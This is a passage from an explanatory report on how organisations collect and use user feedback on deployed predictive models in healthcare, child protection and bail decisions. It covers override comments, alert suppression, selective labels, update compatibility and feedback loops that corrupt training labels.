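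A few users can also dominate the comments. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analyses feedback on software that drafts notes from conversations between doctors and patients. Of 470 physicians, 415 left no feedback, while one left 151 comments. Several complaints about sleep medicine seemed to come from a single specialist, so they showed that the problems existed but not that the software was worse at sleep medicine than at other specialties.

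People comment more often when asked for their opinion. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a study designed to collect physicians' views, 147 of 208 ratings of AI summaries came with a comment, compared with 18 of 47 in the Brussels pilot. The physicians rated 133 of the summaries positively. Their complaints included excessive length, omissions and false information.

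Radiologists often get an agree/disagree button for giving feedback on an AI's findings. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) reports 8,406 voluntary responses from 33 radiologists in Moscow, who agreed with the AI 79.2 percent of the time. The AI processed 593,261 mammography studies during the monitoring period, so the radiologists commented on at most about 1.4 percent of them. Radiologists also asked for new functions, which they could not have done with an agree/disagree button alone, and the developer added fibrocystic changes to the list of findings the AI reports.

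In addition to collecting voluntary feedback, Vasilev and colleagues had an expert radiologist review a random sample of the AI's results, 20 a month at first and 80 a month later. A random sample includes cases that nobody would have clicked on, but the AI's score still depends on the reviewer. The score fell when a different radiologist took over, and the researchers attribute the fall to that change.

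Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The radiologists considered feedback a "must-have" and wanted to mark where on the image the AI had gone wrong, especially when it repeatedly mistook a nipple shadow or a heart-monitor lead for disease. The AI experts wanted more detail, such as the type and cause of each error, because they can learn little about what to change from a simple "incorrect". But both groups warned against adding work. One expert pointed out that one extra click per task becomes 100 for someone who does the task 100 times.

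Many hospitals have no routine way to learn from such reports. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States in 2024. Ten were not monitoring their AI, mostly because their projects were still in evaluation. One radiologist objected to calling an agree/disagree button monitoring, because some people never click it and those who do tend to report errors rather than correct results. The Moscow radiologists mostly clicked "agree", so the direction of the bias may vary, but in both cases the feedback came only from people who chose to give it.

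National figures give only a rough picture of how much hospitals monitor AI. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, cites a survey in which 58.1 percent of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024. The survey analysis in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* counts a hospital as monitoring only if it monitors most or all of its predictive AI. If the 58.1 percent figure follows the same rule, some of the remaining hospitals monitor a few of their tools. Hospitals that do monitor may also do so rarely. A senior informatics officer quoted in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* recalled that the hospital had monitored nothing about five years earlier and had started by checking its models once a year.

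### What giving feedback does to trust

Asking for feedback may also change how users see the system. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) tested this in three online experiments. Each experiment had three rounds, and the system was right 80 percent of the time in every round. It never learned from feedback, although the researchers told many participants that it did.

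In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed 90 images in which the system had tried to find human faces. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also corrected it by deleting boxes or drawing new ones around faces. Half the groups believed the system was learning from their answers. The task was objective because the presence of a face is a matter of fact.

The abstract reports that giving feedback on an objective task lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but the evidence from the first experiment is weaker. People who corrected the boxes did not differ significantly from the others in their trust or their estimates of the system's accuracy, although the difference in estimated accuracy was close to significant (p = 0.050). They did think the system had got worse over time, more so than the others did. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference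 to any measure. The stronger claim comes from the team's 2020 study, and two of the four groups in the new experiment reuse that study's data, so the results are not independent confirmation.

The second experiment used a more subjective task. A system sorted 45 textbook passages into history or computer science and highlighted the five words that had most influenced its choice. Each passage had a correct subject, but people could reasonably disagree about which five words best revealed it. Some of the 144 participants reviewed the results for quality control, some corrected the subject and rated the words, and the rest did the same but also chose better words. The third experiment repeated the task with 94 students and varied the order of the passages. Neither experiment found that giving feedback significantly affected trust or perceived accuracy.

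Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting obvious mistakes draws attention to the system's failures, while choosing words feels more like teaching it to think as you do. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly, because they never varied subjectivity within one task. The image and text tasks also differed in length and in whether the system gave explanations. All the participants had to give feedback, whereas most real users can choose not to.

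The experiments showed more clearly that people perceived trends that did not exist. On average, participants' estimates of the system's accuracy fell over the three rounds of the image task and rose in both text experiments, whatever kind of feedback they gave. An agency that asks its staff whether a model has improved since the last update could therefore get a confident answer even if nothing has changed. It would learn more by testing the old and new versions on the same cases.

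### Making feedback worth giving

Giving feedback should take almost no effort, which is easiest when the request is part of the user's normal work. When a worker overrides a recommendation, a hotline could ask for the reason and offer a short list that includes "new information from the caller", "wrong family or wrong records" and "no time to review", along with an optional comment box. The third option matters because rushed workers would otherwise have to pick an inaccurate reason. Asking for a reason after every accepted recommendation would add hundreds of clicks, so the agency could instead have an experienced worker review a random sample of those calls, as the Moscow team did with mammograms.

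The software should attach context to feedback automatically. The rating tool at the two American health systems recorded the alert and the patient's visit, so clinicians did not have to describe them. Feedback on a predictive model should also include a copy of the score, the data behind it and the model version, because the records may have changed by the time anyone investigates. In Allegheny, researchers had to recalculate old scores to find out which had been wrong.

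Somebody also needs time to read the feedback. Mass General Brigham's staff spend about an hour each working day on override comments and up to another half hour looking into individual cases. Software helps them process the comments, but with roughly 440 for each working day, the hour allows about eight seconds per comment. Software cannot do the whole job. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* first grouped 467 pieces of feedback automatically, and the program set aside 148 as noise even though they clearly contained safety concerns. Some of the radiologists whom Chow and colleagues interviewed had paid time for this work, but one did it unpaid.

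*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a smaller project, in which clinicians left 107 comments over about three months on an AI agent in their record software. The project team investigated each comment and recorded the outcome. Some comments led to a repair, some needed a clearer explanation from the clinician, and others turned out to describe the software working as intended. One was about a patient's information appearing in another patient's record, and the team could not immediately find the cause.

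Users also need a reply. Rubins and colleagues try to answer everyone who leaves a rating comment, and they report that clinicians are often grateful. A radiologist interviewed by Chow and colleagues had learned that coworkers stop reporting problems unless they regularly hear what happened as a result. In *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020), several emergency physicians at Duke University Hospital also wanted to know which sepsis cases the hospital's model had caught and they had missed. None of these studies measured whether replies lead to more or better feedback.

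Collecting feedback and then ignoring it may do harm. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research on human teams in which people who gave their views and were ignored trusted the decision-maker less. Unread comments can also be dangerous. At the two American health systems, clinicians sometimes used the override box to pass on clinical messages, such as a note that a patient's implant was safe for an MRI scan, but the software never sent these comments to the staff who perform the scans. An agency with nobody to read comments would probably do better to leave out the box and spend what time it has reviewing a random sample of cases.

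## Turning user feedback into changes to the model

A worker at the invented hotline overrides a score of 19 and types, "These earlier reports are about the family upstairs." Someone has to check the comment against the records and work out what went wrong before anyone changes the model. Suppose the software matched reports by street address and ignored flat numbers. The agency would then have to match people by name and date of birth and recalculate the affected scores. It would also have to find and correct the same fault in the training data, because a model retrained on uncorrected records would still learn from the wrong families' reports.

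Similar complaints can have quite different causes.

| Cause | Invented comment | What the agency checks | Likely change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data fault | "These reports are about the family upstairs" | The records behind the score | Correct the records, rescore, retrain |
| Wrong threshold | "We keep visiting families just over the cut-off and finding nothing" | The results of visits near the cut-off | Move the cut-off and leave the model alone |
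| Missing information | "The mother started treatment in March" | Whether any database holds this | Add a variable, or have workers weigh it themselves |
| Wrong objective | "It flags custody disputes, not children in danger" | What the label records | Train on another label or change the loss function |
| User error | "The father's conviction should have raised this" | Whether the tool uses convictions | Train staff or reword the screen |

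Allegheny's developers dropped the re-report model because they took one complaint as evidence that it had the wrong objective. The Douglas County staff who expected criminal records to raise a score had misunderstood the tool, so the right response to their comments was better staff training. Blaming user error is convenient for developers because it requires no work on the model, so someone else should check a sample of the comments they attribute to it.

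### Data, loss function and parameters

Training chooses the weights, written θ, that make the following sum as small as possible:

total loss = Σ L(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

Here xᵢ is the information the model has about case i, yᵢ is the label, and the loss function L gives a larger number the further the prediction is from the label. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) uses this sum to classify how a developer can act on feedback, which is by changing the data, the loss function or the parameters, which here means the range of models that training may choose from.

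They combine these three changes with two levels of feedback, which gives six categories. Observation-level feedback concerns particular cases, such as a radiologist's diagnosis for one scan. Domain-level feedback is a general rule, such as one about which region of a scan matters.

Developers can act on the same feedback in three ways. In one example, a public official says that a project proposal should be more likely to get funding if it serves a larger population. A developer could add or remove training cases to strengthen that pattern, add a penalty to the loss for models that break the rule, or allow only models that obey it. Only the last option guarantees that the model will follow the rule, but it is also the riskiest if the official is wrong.

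The line between the two levels is blurry. In another example, a lawyer says that the data include too few people from a minority group. Chen and colleagues class this as observation-level feedback, although it is a claim about the whole dataset. The taxonomy also covers only changes to the model, so it excludes changes such as a new threshold or a different workflow. Chen and colleagues mention that an expert may object to using any model at all, but they leave that case aside.

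The simplest change to the data is to correct a label and retrain the model. This works when the user can see the right answer, as a radiologist often can. A call screener can't see it, because the label records what happens over the next two years. The screener can still correct facts, such as records that belong to another family, and the developer can use those corrections at once. But a screener who says that a score of 19 should have been a 5 is making a competing forecast, which the developer can't test until the outcome is known. The screener's own decision may determine whether anyone ever observes that outcome.

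A developer can increase the effect of a few corrections by giving them extra weight in training. If 40 of 10,000 training cases are corrections and the developer counts each of them 25 times, their share of the data rises from 0.4 to about 9 percent. But people mostly report the errors they notice, so extra weight may improve the model on those cases and make it worse elsewhere. Using each correction to search for every record with the same fault is usually better.

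### Asking about chosen cases and correcting reasons

Developers can use active learning instead of waiting for corrections. An algorithm selects the cases whose labels would be most useful and sends them to an expert to label. *Closing the AI-Loop* (Stübinger and Grosch, 2026) describes three ways to select these cases. Uncertainty sampling takes the cases with the least certain predictions, such as scans given a 50 percent chance of disease. Query by committee trains several models and takes the cases on which their predictions differ. Expected model change takes the cases whose labels would change the model's weights most. Ideally, the model reaches the same accuracy with far fewer labels.

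The scans that confuse a model may be the ones on which specialists disagree, so the labels collected through active learning can be unusually unreliable. Stübinger and Grosch list inconsistent answers as a weakness of the method, along with users' frustration at having no control over what they are asked. Uncertainty sampling also misses the model's confident errors, for the same reason that deferral does. To catch some of these, a hospital could reserve part of its experts' time for randomly chosen scans. Active learning is less useful to a hotline, since no expert can supply the outcome of a call that came in this morning.

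A model can also give the right answer for a bad reason. Suppose it flags a chest X-ray because it has mistaken a heart-monitor lead for disease, and the patient happens to have the disease. Confirming the answer would reinforce the mistake. Chen and colleagues describe methods that let an expert correct the explanation too. The expert marks how much each feature of a case should matter, and the developer adds a penalty for departing from those marks. One version is

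new loss = old loss + λ × Σ (gᵢⱼ − sᵢⱼ)²

where gᵢⱼ is how much feature j contributed to the model's output for case i, sᵢⱼ is how much the expert says it should have contributed, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the heart-monitor lead, s would be zero. The Thai radiologists who wanted to mark where their AI had gone wrong were asking for a way to give this kind of feedback.

The method depends on the expert being right about which features matter. Caseworkers in Douglas County said their tool gave too much weight to parents' drinking. If drinking does predict removal that strongly, penalizing that variable would make the forecasts worse. The method also needs an accurate measure of each feature's contribution, since otherwise training could improve the explanation without changing how the model reaches its answer.

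### Predicting overrides to silence alerts

Software can also use past overrides to predict which alerts a clinician will dismiss, then leave those alerts out to spare the clinician an interruption. Baron (2021) tested this idea with 60,399 alerts that warned clinicians at eight hospitals in the Partners Healthcare System about duplicate laboratory tests. The study trained logistic regression models to predict whether the clinician would cancel the test. Given one alert that a clinician followed and one that a clinician did not, the best model ranked the followed one higher about 82 percent of the time.

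Adding this model to the software could have avoided more than 1,900 alerts and led to fewer than 200 extra duplicate tests. That is at least nine fewer alerts for each extra test, which seems a good trade-off when the blood test is cheap. These figures are calculated from past data, though, and the hospitals did not run the alerts this way. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of alerts and drug safety, reports that learned suppression of alerts has been shown to be feasible in single-site studies.

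The cost figure includes only tests that clinicians would have cancelled after seeing the alert, so it omits correct alerts they would have ignored. Some of the patterns behind the predictions, such as an abnormal earlier result, are good reasons to repeat a test, but others have little bearing on whether the patient needs it. Clinicians followed the advice less often when they ordered the test outside a visit, such as during a phone call, and some clinicians followed it more often than others.

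Clinicians often override alerts they should have followed. Nanji and colleagues reviewed 157,483 medication alerts, of which clinicians overrode 82,889, and judged only about half of the overrides appropriate, according to HealthExec's *Study*. A model trained to predict overrides would treat the inappropriate ones as equally good reasons to suppress an alert.

Silencing an alert that a clinician would have ignored does no immediate harm, but it hides the reason the clinician ignored it. A doctor who never has time to discuss the shingles vaccine dismisses the same alerts as a doctor whose patients don't need it. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (Chen, Chokshi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system at NYU that aims to cut low-value alerts about that vaccine. If such a system learns to stop alerting the busy doctor, the patients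 remain unvaccinated and the hospital loses the evidence that the doctor needed more time or a nurse's help.

Some alerts also work after the clinician has dismissed them. HealthExec's *JAMIA* describes a study of 487 medication alerts in which clinicians initially overrode 400, yet 228 of the drugs were changed or stopped within 24 hours. Clinicians had initially accepted only 87 alerts, so at least 141 of these changes followed an override. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, but training a model on clinicians' initial responses would mean labelling all 141 alerts as useless.

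There are safer ways to reduce alerts. Rabbani, Ma and colleagues (2023) built a tool that predicts the result of a repeat laboratory test, so it can advise against tests that would reveal little. That prediction is about the patient and does not depend on the doctor's habits.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center also predicted overrides, but people decided which changes to make. Siru Liu and colleagues trained a model on two years of responses to alerts and turned its predictions into readable rules. One rule was that clinicians tend to dismiss breast cancer screening alerts for hospice patients. Of 1,727 suggested changes, 76 matched changes that staff later made by hand, and interviews with clinicians supported another 20. These 96 changes would have removed 9.3 percent of nearly 3 million alerts, but they were less than 6 percent of the suggestions. Applying every suggestion automatically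 would therefore have made many changes that nobody had endorsed. Some of the dismissals turned out to reflect problems with workflow, education or staffing.

### Whose corrections should count for more

Two workers say that a report belongs to another family, and a third says that it belongs to this one. On past cases with known answers, the first two were each right 60 percent of the time and the third was right 90 percent of the time. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the workers judged independently, the odds that the third worker is right are

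(0.9 / 0.1) ÷ (0.6 / 0.4)² = 9 ÷ 2.25 = 4 to 1

A majority vote would have picked the answer that is probably wrong. The calculation would not hold if the first two workers had discussed the report. A worker's reliability may also vary with the task, so someone good at spotting mismatched records may be poor at judging which families need a visit.

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to clinicians' overrides, distinguishing five reasons for them that call for different responses. If the clinician knows something about the patient that the record lacks, the developer should add that information. If a clinician with the same information disagrees with the advice, the override should change how the model values the treatment. Overrides caused by a lack of time or staff are not evidence about the advice, so the developer should leave them out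 of the feedback. If a clinic's rules forbid the treatment, the model should take account of the rules. If the clinician agrees with the advice but lacks the skill or confidence to carry it out, the clinician needs support.

Their main example is a heart failure drug that guidelines recommend. Suppose 70 percent of a group of clinicians have little experience with it and refer their patients to a cardiologist instead. A model that counts every override equally will learn that referral is better and stop recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this "suppression bias". To prevent it, they give each clinician's response the weight

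β₀ + β₁ × κ

where κ is the clinician's estimated capability in that area, from 0 to 1, and β₀ and β₁ are positive numbers that the developer chooses.

The formula doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose the inexperienced 70 percent have a κ of 0.2, as in the paper, and the other 30 percent have a κ of 0.9 and all accept the advice. If the model adds up the responses as weighted votes, the experienced group outweighs the other only if β₁ is more than about three times β₀. Otherwise, the model still learns to drop the drug.

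Estimating κ is harder, because clinicians do not label their overrides as a lack of skill. The method instead infers capability from how well the current model predicts each clinician's choices. An expert who correctly rejects bad advice may therefore look incompetent and lose influence when the model most needs correcting. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and propose checking the trained model against patients' outcomes on separate cases. They also warn that if the most capable clinicians share a mistaken habit, the weights will amplify it.

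Once a model stops giving a piece of advice, users can no longer follow or override it, so no new feedback can show that dropping it was a mistake. Singh and colleagues recommend monitoring what the system no longer recommends and occasionally bringing it back for testing. The same precaution would suit silenced alerts. Singh and colleagues' framework came out of a company's work with clinicians, and they have not yet reported tests of its predictions.

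### Testing an update before release

In a held-out test, the developer runs the old and new models on cases used neither to train them nor to choose the change. Without this test, the developer learns only that the new model fits the corrections, which is weak evidence of how it performs on other cases.

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, show the difference in a simple computer game. Participants corrected the moves of a software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid, and the system then switched to whichever of several ready-made agents best matched their corrections. In the group that received every update automatically, the new agent did better than the old one in 74 percent of comparisons on the board used for feedback, but in only 65 percent when scores were averaged over 18 boards. More than a third of the updates therefore failed to improve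 the average score, even though each new agent was the closest available match to the participant's corrections.

In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*, Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers questions about cancer drug trials and turns corrections into reusable rules. After corrections on 299 questions, the system's F1 score on 1,201 others rose from 77.9 to 84.9 percent. F1 falls when the system misses correct values or gives wrong ones. To check that the system had not just memorised answers, they repeated the experiment with corrections from only half of the trials. On the other half, the share of correct values still rose from 84.1 to 90.5 percent.

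But the score for one type of question, about drugs that block blood vessel growth, fell from 100 to 5.9 percent because the system applied a rule it had learned for a similar type. Only 17 of the 1,201 questions were of this type, so the drop lowered the overall average by little more than one point, and anyone who checked only the average would have released the update. A hotline should therefore compare the old and new models separately for infants, for families with no history and for each large group it serves. Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that an expert should approve each learned rule. They simulated the corrections using the reference answers, so the gain shows what error-free feedback could achieve. Feedback from real users would probably achieve less.

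### When a more accurate model makes decisions worse

An update can pass all these tests and still do harm, because users have learned where the old model fails. Suppose the old model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, all of a kind the user knows to check for. The user catches 80 and misses 20. The new model makes only 70 errors, but 40 are of a kind the user has stopped checking for, so the user misses at least those 40.

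| Errors in 1,000 cases (invented figures) | Old model | New model, same habits | New model, after the user adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the kind the user always checked | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Of the kind the user had stopped checking | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Caught by the user | 80 | 24 | 56 |
| Surviving | 20 | 46 | 14 |

The model's errors fall by 30 percent, but the errors that reach people more than double. If the user learns to catch 80 percent of the new kind as well, only 14 errors reach people and the update is worthwhile. The user has to catch more than 65 percent of the new kind for the result to be better than with the old model.

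Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, observed this effect in an online game. Players decided whether each of 150 objects was defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80 percent of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also have the computer work out the answer, for no gain or loss. Accepting all of Marvin's advice would have earned nothing on average, so players could profit only by learning which objects, such as blue squares, Marvin got wrong.

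After 75 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 percent. When its remaining errors were of kinds the players already knew, players did better than they would have without the update. When the update introduced new kinds of error, players did worse than with the old, less accurate Marvin while they relearned when to trust it. The players learned after every object whether they had been right. Call screeners rarely find out whether they were right, so they might take much longer to adapt.

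Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. When they retrained models on 5,000 examples instead of 200, this share ranged from 40 percent, for a model predicting deaths in hospital, to 76 percent. The 40 percent figure calls for caution, because a new model that fails on 60 percent of the cases the old one got right can match its accuracy only if the old one was right at most 62.5 percent of the time. The reported improvement was in how well the models ranked patients, so their yes-or-no answers may not have improved.

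A high score does not guarantee safety either. In the invented example, if the 30 familiar errors were left over from the old model, the new model gets 860 of the old model's 900 correct answers right. Its compatibility is 96 percent, yet it makes 70 errors in total, more than twice the 30 left over. Safety depends on whether the new errors fall where users have stopped checking, which the score does not measure.

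Developers can make an update more compatible by changing the loss function. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty, multiplied by a chosen number λ, for errors on cases that the old model got right, so each of those cases counts 1 + λ times in training. In their tests, a moderate penalty improved compatibility with little drop in performance, while a heavy one made the new model noticeably worse. Users also differ in what they have learned to check, so *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailors this penalty to each user.

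Agencies should at least tell users when they update a model, because users may not notice the change. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) had 252 people search for matches to American Civil War portraits. Each search used one of two face recognition models, chosen at random. The old model returned 378 candidates on average and the new one 20. Yet when people said whether the model had changed since their previous search, they were right only 49 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

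Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to understand how or why an update has changed a system. A doctor who enters the same symptoms for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, might get different diagnoses, and the newer one may be wrong. Announcing that the model is now more accurate could make the problem worse by encouraging users to check it less.

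Showing people examples of what has changed may help more. Solomon and colleagues showed some participants the old and new agents side by side on the board where they had given feedback, and others on a board where the two agents' scores differed most. When an update had made the agent worse overall, the first group correctly rejected it in 42.0 percent of their choices, compared with 72.7 percent for the second group. The researchers used the game's true scoring rule to find the board with the largest difference. A hotline could do something similar only with old cases whose outcomes it knows. It could show workers the calls on which the two models disagree and what later happened to the children.

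## How past decisions and user approval distort what the model learns

Old cases with known outcomes are an imperfect test of an update, because earlier decisions often determined which outcomes became known. Records later added to the training data can also mislead developers. A reviewer may approve the model's mistake, a treatment may prevent a death that the model was right to predict, and a user may approve of an answer because it is flattering.

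### Cases whose outcome nobody saw

A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases that person. If the judge detains the defendant, the outcome can never be known. Researchers use the term "selective labels" when an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be observed.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes how past decisions affect training. The developer wants P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome Y given the recorded information X. The records provide only P(Y | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means that the decision allowed someone to see the outcome. For bail, this is the risk among people whom a judge released. Judges notice things in the courtroom that the database lacks, so the people they release are probably safer than the people they detain with the same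 recorded information. If so, a model trained on the released people will underestimate the risk of those detained.

Suppose workers at the invented hotline never make visits in response to one kind of call, such as anonymous reports about families new to the county. The hotline gets 50 of these calls a year, and 10 of the children come to harm, which is twice the average rate. Because nobody visits, the agency's records show no harm. If the model first gives these calls an average score, it will score them lower after the agency retrains it on 50 apparently harmless examples. The lower score gives workers another reason not to visit, so next year's records look the same. Allegheny's developers left uninvestigated calls out of the training data. This avoids the false labels, but the model's risk scores for these calls are then based on other families, who may be quite different.

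The usual statistical correction gives under-represented cases more weight. If workers visit one in five calls of a certain kind, each visited call can count five times in training. Weighting fails if workers choose whom to visit using information that the records lack. It also cannot help with a kind of call that nobody visits. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that such complete gaps are likely wherever experts make the decisions, because experts agree about easy cases and the law settles others. In New Hampshire, for instance, people charged with murder may be ineligible for release.

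### Using disagreement and agreement between experts

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method called contraction for testing a model despite missing outcomes. It relies on some judges being more lenient than others. For example, a court might randomly assign 1,000 defendants to a strict judge and another 1,000 to a lenient one.

| Invented figures | Released | Failed to return |
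|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 700 | 112 |
| Lenient judge | 900 | 180 |
| Lenient judge's releases, minus the 200 the model ranks riskiest | 700 | 84 |

The court knows what happened to all 900 people the lenient judge released, so it can work out the result if the model had picked 200 of them to detain. That leaves 700 releases, the same number as the strict judge made, but with 28 fewer failures. The model therefore chose the extra detentions better than the strict judge did. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), researchers who applied contraction to real bail data found that algorithms could outperform some judges.

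The comparison is fair only if the two judges saw similar defendants. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a manual on studies of this kind, notes that courts and agencies often assign cases at random, or nearly so because of rotating shifts. The manual adds that the choice of judge must affect outcomes only through the decision. If the lenient judge's court also texted defendants a reminder of their trial date, contraction would attribute the effect of the reminders to the model.

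Contraction cannot assess the model on the 100 people whom even the lenient judge detained, and it tests a model without providing any labels to train one. At a hotline, night and weekend staff may get different kinds of calls than other staff, so calls may not be assigned randomly enough for contraction to work. Contraction would also provide no information about the 50 calls that no worker acts on.

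De-Arteaga and colleagues' 2018 method does the opposite and learns from experts where they agree. The developer first trains a model to predict the screener's decision, which is recorded for every call. If the predicted chance of an investigation is below 5 percent, the developer assumes the screeners were right to close the call and labels it as if no removal would have followed.

Researchers tried the substitute labels on the first report about each of 47,305 Allegheny children. The labels made almost no difference to overall accuracy, apparently because screeners were rarely consistent enough about closing a call. The researchers then altered the data to simulate screeners who confidently and correctly closed many more calls. A model trained only on investigated calls did badly on the closed ones, and the substitute labels corrected this. Testing only on investigated calls would have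 missed the problem.

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version of the method that also uses agreement among screeners to correct recorded outcomes. A child can be in danger and need services without needing removal from home, so a model trained on removals may rank such a child too low. Each call has only one screener's decision on record, so the researchers could not count how many screeners agreed. Instead, they checked whether the prediction of that decision depended on the past choices of many screeners or only a few. In the hotline data, they found calls that screeners consistently treated as high risk although the removal label did not reflect it, and their method identified these calls more precisely.

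Both versions assume that experts who agree are right. This is false at the invented hotline, where the workers agree that anonymous reports about new families need no visit. The method would therefore label all 50 calls harmless and be wrong about 10. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that agreement can come from a shared bias and that the data alone cannot rule this out. They suggest comparing results across demographic groups, which may give a warning but no proof.

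*Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) finds the same difficulty in court records. It compares ways of guessing how the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights would have decided cases that never reached it. One way treats a unanimous decision by the seven judges of the lower chamber as correct, although the Grand Chamber sometimes overturns the lower chamber.

An outside figure can sometimes narrow the possibilities. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, studied 54,746 British women aged 45 or under. About 51 percent had a mammogram within ten years, and doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 3 percent of those women. National statistics put the rate for all women of this age at about 2 percent. If u is the rate among women without a mammogram, then

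0.02 = 0.51 × 0.03 + 0.49 × u

so u is about 1 percent. Balachandar and colleagues build this total into their model. They also assume that some facts about a woman affect whether she gets a test only through her risk of cancer. Child protection has no equally reliable total, because harm that nobody reports is missing from every count.

The most dependable remedy is to visit a random sample of these calls. If the invented agency visited 10 of the 50, it would find on average 2 children who would otherwise come to harm, close to the 2.3 it finds in ten visits the model recommends. It would have about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one. The visits would also provide the first true labels for such calls, which could be used to train the next model. But the agency would have to accept sending investigators to families whom neither its workers nor its model had singled out.

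### Labels that repeat the model's mistakes

A hospital that reviews every case can still collect bad labels. Suppose a model misreads 100 of 1,000 scans, and reviewers who see its answers never change a correct one. If automation bias leads them to accept 60 of the errors, they record only 40 corrections. The hospital sees 4 percent disagreement and concludes that the model is 96 percent accurate, when it is actually 90 percent accurate.

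| Share of the 100 errors that reviewers let pass (invented figures) | Corrections recorded | Apparent accuracy | Wrong labels for retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 fewer than the 100 errors, or 70 | 93% | 30 |
| 60% | 40 | 96% | 60 |
| 80% | 20 | 98% | 80 |

The model is the same in every row, so its apparent accuracy rises only because people check it less. The next model will learn the uncorrected errors in the last column as if they were correct. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), a study of clinicians labelling medical text with a model's help, warns that a model trained on its own suggestions could become more confident in its mistakes.

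Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated how a model's errors build up over repeated updates, using the records of 31,269 intensive care patients in Boston, about 10 percent of whom died. In the simulation, the model sometimes predicts death for a patient who would have lived. A clinician who trusts the prediction switches the patient from treatment to palliative care, and the patient dies. The death makes the prediction look correct, and the next update trains the model on that record.

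When the simulated clinicians always followed the model, its false positive rate kept rising as it was updated. In one test, the model still ranked patients by risk about as accurately as before, but it predicted death for more of them. A hospital that monitored only ranking accuracy would have missed the rise in false positives.

When the labels were clean, a model updated every year did better than one trained on data up to 1997 and never updated, but it did worse when the labels were corrupted. The updated model deteriorated much more slowly if clinicians followed it less often. Having clinicians trust the model less as its false positive rate rose helped with one type of model but not with another, whose errors on the original data fell even as it got worse on new patients.

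A follow-up study, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), looked for ways to limit the damage. Keeping the data from before the model's launch helped because it reduced the share of corrupted labels. Simpler models were also less affected, since they were less able to fit the false labels. Having people correct a random half of the errors protected the model more than halving the errors with a stricter threshold, which removes only borderline errors and leaves those the model made with high confidence in the records.

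Software was much worse at finding the corrupted labels. On a set of loan records, none of the three methods tested did better than chance. In the intensive care data, the most effective fix was to discard every new case that the model had predicted would end in death. This also discards many correct labels, so a hospital would need a lot of data to use this method.

These simulations are deliberately pessimistic. Most assume that every wrong prediction of death comes true, which would require clinicians to follow the model blindly and patients to die as a result. They show how errors can grow under those conditions, but not how fast they grow in a real ward.

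### Judging a sample without the model

The remedy for labels shaped by the model is a blind audit, in which reviewers judge a random sample of cases without seeing the model's answers. If the hospital with the 1,000 scans did this for 200 of them, it should find about 20 disagreements, or 10 percent, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Even this small sample would show that the model is not 96 percent accurate. The Moscow expert who reviewed a random sample of mammograms was checking the AI's results, so may still have been influenced by them.

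Adam and colleagues (2022) recommend recording the clinician's opinion just before and just after the prediction appears, for a random fraction of patients. The first answer provides the blind label, and comparing it with the second shows how much the prediction changed the clinician's opinion. No patient has to go without the model's help. The audit assumes that the first answer is usually right. If reviewers working alone make many mistakes, those mistakes will cause some of the disagreements, and the hospital will need a second reviewer or a better test to settle them.

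Blind labels can also limit how far a model drifts. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied models that train partly on their own output, such as photo-tagging software whose tags end up online and in the next training set. Suppose each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the model, and that training makes the model at most δ more biased than its data. They proved that the bias can then never grow beyond

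δ × (m + k) / m

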